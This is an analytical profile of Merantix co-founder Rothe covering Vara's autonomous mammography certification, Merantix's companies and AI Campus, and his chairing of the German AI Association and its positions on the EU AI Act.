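### Screening without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced a European certificate that allows its software to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them. The certificate applies only to organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every other case. Chief executive Jonas Muff said it is the first such clearance for breast-screening AI (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*). The certificate brings the company close to the plan in Rothe's slides, although the software in the German study tagged 56.7%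 of examinations as normal, well short of 97%.

*Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's main study tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

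The counts behind that calculation suggest that it may understate how many cancers automatic reading would miss. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or about one in 7,700. In the control group, where the software did not show radiologists the tag, they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. The difference may be due to chance, since the numbers are small and the groups were not random. Radiologists may also have looked less closely at images that the software had already called normal, in which case the AI group's figure is too low. Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked.

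Vara is widely used in Germany. Rothe told Tech.co in 2023 that a third of the country's screening centres had it, and Vara's study summary gives 40%. By June 2026, the company claimed more than half of the national programme (Vara, 2026). Growth in use could explain the higher figures, but Constantin found that the company's market-share figures disagreed across three documents.

Rothe co-founded the studio that started and backed Vara, and he presented the company's plan in public early on. Muff is its chief executive, and HealthCapital's *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* names Stefan Bunk as Vara's chief technology officer. Rothe is not an author of the Nature Medicine study, and The Org does not list Vara among his board positions.

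### Other companies and Merantix Momentum

The Org lists board roles for Rothe at Cambrium, Deltia and Briink, among others. Cambrium designs proteins as materials, partly to replace petroleum-based ones. Deltia uses AI to analyse how work is done in factories, and Briink's software helps companies with sustainability reporting.

In 2021, Merantix's announcements included Kausa and SiaSearch, which made a search engine for the large amounts of sensor data that test cars record, as examples of its studio companies. The examples from 2026 are revel8, Deltia, Vara and Cambrium. An omission from such a short list does not show whether a company closed, was sold or seemed less newsworthy. The announcements are a poor guide to the studio's success rate because they favour companies that are doing well.

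Merantix Momentum earns money by building AI systems for other businesses, while the studio and the funds depend on the value of their shares in startups. Nicole Büttner founded Momentum and ran it until she moved to Merantix Capital full time in 2026. According to EU-Startups, it has more than 70 engineers and does more than 100 projects a year. If both figures are roughly right, that is well under one engineer-year per project, so most of its projects must be fairly small.

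Rothe told Tech.co that a company can find uses for AI by looking for steps to improve in its existing work or by checking whether it is making good use of its data. He said the harder part is often getting departments to cooperate, because one team often needs data that another team has.

### The AI Campus and AI House Davos

Merantix opened the AI Campus at Berlin's Nordbahnhof in April 2021. YPOG gives its size as 5,200 square metres and Schulte as 5,400. The Merantix venture studio was already five years old by then, although *The AI startup scene* (Orth, 2021) reports that the founders had "just opened" it there.

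The campus began as shared offices for the studio's own companies. Merantix then decided to bring in other groups that affect how AI develops, including researchers, established companies, investors and policymakers. Rothe told Tech.co that his aim was to "have them all use one coffee machine". By 2023 the residents included Volkswagen's AI team, Amazon and the venture investor Index.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
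|---|---|---|
| Resident companies | around 90 | more than 80 |
| Events a year | 250 (projected) | about 300 |
| Registered desks | 1,000 | not reported |

The number of companies has therefore stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while the number of events has grown. A thousand desks in the original 5,200 square metres would leave about 5 square metres per desk, including corridors and event rooms. That is tight, so the figure for "registered desks" may include people who share desks.

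*Digdeep Podcast* (2025), a note from the Munich research centre MCML, says Merantix "has grown to 1,500 employees in eight years". That figure is almost certainly too high for Merantix's own staff, since its services company, Momentum, has only about 70 engineers. It probably includes everyone who works at the campus.

Invest in Berlin describes the campus as not-for-profit. Merantix can still benefit indirectly, because its startups find employees, advisers and first customers among the other residents. Merantix uses this access to attract founders to the fund.

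Rothe also helped start AI House Davos, which hosts discussions about AI in the Swiss town. Merantix counts it and an AI hub in London as part of its group.

### Current positions

Rothe is now co-founder and general partner of Merantix Capital, the group's investment firm. A general partner runs a fund and chooses its investments. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin AI Fund Merantix Closes €103M Round* (2026) and Merantix's team page, *Building and investing in AI*, both give him and Locher this title. His earlier title, "chief technical officer", dates from the years when Merantix mainly built its own companies. The Org also lists him on the AI Campus's advisory board.

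## The German AI Association and his views on regulation (2018 to 2026)

Rothe's main political role is chairing the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which he and other AI entrepreneurs founded in 2018. Until 2026 its members were mainly startups and small or mid-sized firms.

### Members, money and lobbying

In a press release of 3 June 2026, the KI Bundesverband (2026) claimed more than 650 member companies, but that figure is too high. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V.* (2026), lists 635 members at the end of May, of which 66 were individuals and 569 were companies or other organisations. Even with the 15 companies that the association welcomed in mid-June, the total would be only 584.

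The association declared lobbying expenses of €70,001 to €80,000 for 2025 and the equivalent of one full-time lobbyist. These expenses equalled about 40% of its income from membership fees, which was €180,001 to €190,000. It reported no donations and no public grants above €10,000. The lobbying budget is small for 15 policy projects, which range from data protection to public procurement, but total spending is probably higher because a wholly owned subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, also lobbies for the association under a separate registration.

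The register lists Rothe as one of seven people who lobby in person. The association talks to ministries and members of parliament, sends them position papers and organises events. In Brussels it also works through the European AI Forum, an umbrella group whose president, Daniel Abbou, is the German association's managing director. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Robert Kilian, the association's board member for regulation, to its advisory forum on the AI Act.

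### From founding member to chair

Tech.co calls Rothe a "founding board member". The association's own press releases confirm that he was a founding member and a long-serving board member, but not that he was on the first board. He was on the board by November 2021, when members elected three others to join him and Jörg Bienert, the president. In the announcement by the KI Bundesverband (2021), Rothe said he cared most about close contact with policymakers, which could bring better funding for AI and clearer regulation.

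Bienert was still chair in April 2025, when the KI Bundesverband (2025) commented on the new German government's coalition agreement. That November the members elected Rothe to succeed him, for a term that runs to 2028. According to the KI Bundesverband (2025), Bienert became a deputy managing director. The other board members are:

- Robert Kilian of the legal AI company Noxtua, for regulation and finance
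- Andreas Blattmann of the image-model company Black Forest Labs, for technology and innovation
- Philipp Müller of the retail computer-vision company Signatrix, for projects and business
- Annika von Mutius of the recruitment startup Empion, for government relations

At the same meeting, the association changed its rules to admit companies that employ their own AI teams. KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026) gives the threshold as ten full-time staff in a separate AI department and lists the first 15 members under the new rule, including the engine maker DEUTZ and the retailer Tchibo. Rothe said using AI consistently in German industry was the key to a strong economy. The change suits his business, since Merantix offers established companies access to AI startups.

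However, admitting large users of AI could make it harder for the association to agree on its positions. In March 2026, three months before it began admitting them, the association asked lawmakers to stop large users from passing their legal duties on to small suppliers by contract.

### How the AI Act classifies risk

The AI Act's duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. Some high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, are products or safety parts of products that already need outside certification under other EU laws listed in Annex I. Others have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, check training data, document the system, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the rules before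 selling it. For chatbots and AI-generated media, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems have few or no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and the strictest rules apply to those that pose a "systemic risk".

### The 2023 interview

Rothe spoke to Tech.co in 2023, just after the European Parliament agreed on its version of the Act. "I think nobody's against regulation," he said, and he accepted bans on uses such as manipulating elections or misusing personal data. He wanted rules for specific uses because he saw AI as neither good nor bad in itself. He also thought people should hold AI to the same standards as humans, who make mistakes too.

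He worried most about the high-risk class, which includes healthcare and mobility, areas where AI could also do the most good. He feared that too much regulation too early would create uncertainty, leading investors and skilled staff to avoid these areas or move to less useful ones. He therefore wanted governments to encourage work on high-risk systems.

This is a better argument against unclear rules than against strict ones, because investors can plan for a known cost, even a large one. The potential rewards don't settle how strict the rules should be either, because the people who profit from a faulty product are usually not the patients it harms. Vara's breast-screening software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical product, and strict product rules did not keep it off the market. But we can't tell from one successful company how many others investors decided not to fund.

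The association was much harsher at the time. In June 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023) accused the Parliament of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of new technology. Bienert warned that the definition of AI could cover almost any advanced software, including rule-based spreadsheets. The association also opposed extra duties for foundation models, the large models that many applications are built on, and instead proposed a general duty to label AI-generated content. Rothe was on the board, but the quotations are from Bienert and Abbou. When the Parliament adopted the Act, KI Bundesverband's *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) called it a compromise with "acceptable elements" that could still become a "bureaucratic monster".

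Nicole Büttner of Merantix wrote a December 2023 Tech.eu article on the Act, so it is not evidence of Rothe's views.

### "Far too onerous", but irrelevant to most companies

In *Trump is a gift to European AI*, an opinion piece for the startup news site Sifted, Kilian and Rothe (2025) criticised regulation and urged people to build companies in Europe. They wrote that a decade of EU technology regulation, culminating in the AI Act, "was far too onerous" and had badly hurt Europe's productivity. The Act itself can have done little of that damage by March 2025, because it had been in force for only seven months and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

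They also wrote that the Act "does not affect 80-90% of enterprises", without giving a source for the figure. They said this was because these companies either use nothing that counts as an AI system or have no high-risk systems, and so only need to follow transparency rules. They cited, for example, Commission guidance that excludes linear and logistic regression, simple statistical methods that banks often use to judge credit risk. This reading of the definition was much narrower than the one Bienert had feared in 2023.

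"Does not affect" is still too strong, because companies with transparency duties are affected, if only lightly. Since February 2025 the Act had also required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff understood those systems well enough. The association itself later complained that this duty applied even to the smallest firms. It would be more defensible to say that 80 to 90% of companies do not face the Act's heaviest duties.

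In an undated summary of its survey of 113 AI startups in the EU, the KI Bundesverband reports that 33 to 50% of their AI systems would be high-risk, compared with the 5 to 15% that the Commission had assumed. This is a share of the systems that AI startups make, while Kilian and Rothe's figure, which seems to conflict with it, is a share of all enterprises, most of which don't develop AI.

Both can be true. Suppose a region has 1,000 enterprises, of which 20 are AI startups with one product each. If half of those products are high-risk, 10 startups have a high-risk system. If 100 of the other 980 enterprises also have one, the total is 110, and 89% of enterprises have none.

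The survey's range is also uncertain. The summary does not explain how the startups were chosen or who classified their systems, and startups worried about the Act may have been more likely to answer. The survey was also based on a draft, and the final Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, which should reduce the share. Even so, the survey's figure is the more relevant one for the companies Rothe represents and funds. Half of the startups expected the Act to slow down innovation, and 16% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. Among the venture investors surveyed, 73% expected European startups to become less competitive. These predictions came from people with a stake in the outcome and were made before the rules applied.

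Rothe also has a stake in regulation. He is a general partner of Merantix Capital, as the article's author note disclosed, so he stands to gain if lighter rules make its companies cheaper to run or easier to fund. The Org also lists him as a board observer at Vara. Both the claim that most companies are unaffected and the complaint about onerous rules fit the interests of an investor who wants founders to come to Europe and the rules to be relaxed. Kilian's interests were more mixed, since he then ran CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems and could gain customers from stricter rules.

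Other investors went further in June 2025. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that a letter with close to 30 supporters called for a pause, but does not name Rothe among them.

### The case for keeping the safeguards

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* that Europe's startups suffer mainly from ordinary bureaucracy. Risto Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Sten Tamkivi is a partner at the venture fund Plural, so investors are not united on this question. Uuk and Tamkivi point out that founding a company online in Estonia takes ten minutes and costs about €200, while in Belgium it costs over €1,000 in notary fees and may take weeks. The strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on about ten of the world's best-funded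 companies, so dropping independent safety tests for them would not help European startups.

This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, but it doesn't address Rothe's main complaint, which was about startups that build high-risk applications. Those startups have to meet the Act's duties whatever their size. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, raises a broader objection that does apply to them. She argues that the EU's turn to deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting standards, and that technological sovereignty depends on investment and on Europe's own digital infrastructure.

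Rothe does not appear to have replied to either article. As chair, however, he has moved closer to Uuk and Tamkivi's diagnosis. In March 2026 the Commission proposed EU Inc., an optional company form that founders could register online within 48 hours and use in all 27 member states. In the KI Bundesverband's response (2026), Rothe called fragmentation the biggest disadvantage of doing business in Europe. This implies that it is a bigger problem than the AI Act, though the Act could still be a serious one. He promised to defend the proposal against national interests and attempts to water it down.

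### Simplifying the AI Act

The main dispute over the Act during his time as chair has been about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, shortly before his election. KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025) welcomed it and quoted Kilian and Abbou. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set out the detailed position in March 2026. As chair, Rothe shares responsibility for the statement, but he seems to have said little about the Omnibus in his own name.

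The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, and to decide the exact start itself. The association asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It called these "firm outer limits", but also wanted them to move automatically if the standards were late. Companies would not have to depend on the Commission's discretion, but they still wouldn't know the date for certain.

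The association also wanted to end the requirement for makers to register Annex III systems they have judged not to be high-risk. They would still have to document that judgement and show it to the authorities on request. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted to keep registration. The committee has a good case, because authorities can't easily request documents about systems they don't know exist.

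The association defended other parts of the Act. It wanted to keep the staff-training duty and the assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, but make both easier to carry out. It also opposed moving regulated products out of the Act's direct scope, because companies that sell in several industries would then face different AI rules in each.

In Germany, the association was again concerned about fragmentation. In *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), KI Bundesverband praises a rule in the government's draft law that lets a company test a high-risk system in real conditions if the authority does not answer within 30 days. But it warns that a company selling AI to schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities, and asks for a single point of contact.

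### Sovereignty and severe risks

Rothe has linked European sovereignty mainly to having strong AI companies in Europe. When he was elected, he said closer ties between industry and AI companies would help determine whether Europe could produce new global champions. The association wants government contracts to go to German AI companies. It also wants a national set of AI models and cloud services that reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, and both measures would give its members more business.

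His strongest warning about AI came in a letter of 7 May 2026. Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026), in *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, described AI models as offensive cyber weapons. They cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. They wrote that Europe had no access to such models and was not prepared for states or criminals to use them. (They evidently meant the EU, since a British institute had run the tests.)

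The letter calls for European systems to detect and repel AI-assisted attacks, a place for AI models in national security planning, a task force of experts from business, research and the security agencies, and public money for research that tests models by attacking them. The lobby register lists a paper with the same date, very probably this letter, under the aim of creating a German AI safety institute. The association sent the paper to members of parliament, the Chancellery and nine ministries.

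The letter is about people using AI to cause harm. Rothe appears to have said little or nothing in public about other catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of advanced AI systems. The association's most relevant position is on how the Act identifies general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The association wants to drop this threshold and judge models mainly by their capabilities and effects, because efficient models can now match much larger ones.

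Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while many capabilities become clear only through later tests. The current law also allows for errors in both directions, since a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Removing the threshold would therefore take away an early warning without giving the Commission any new power.
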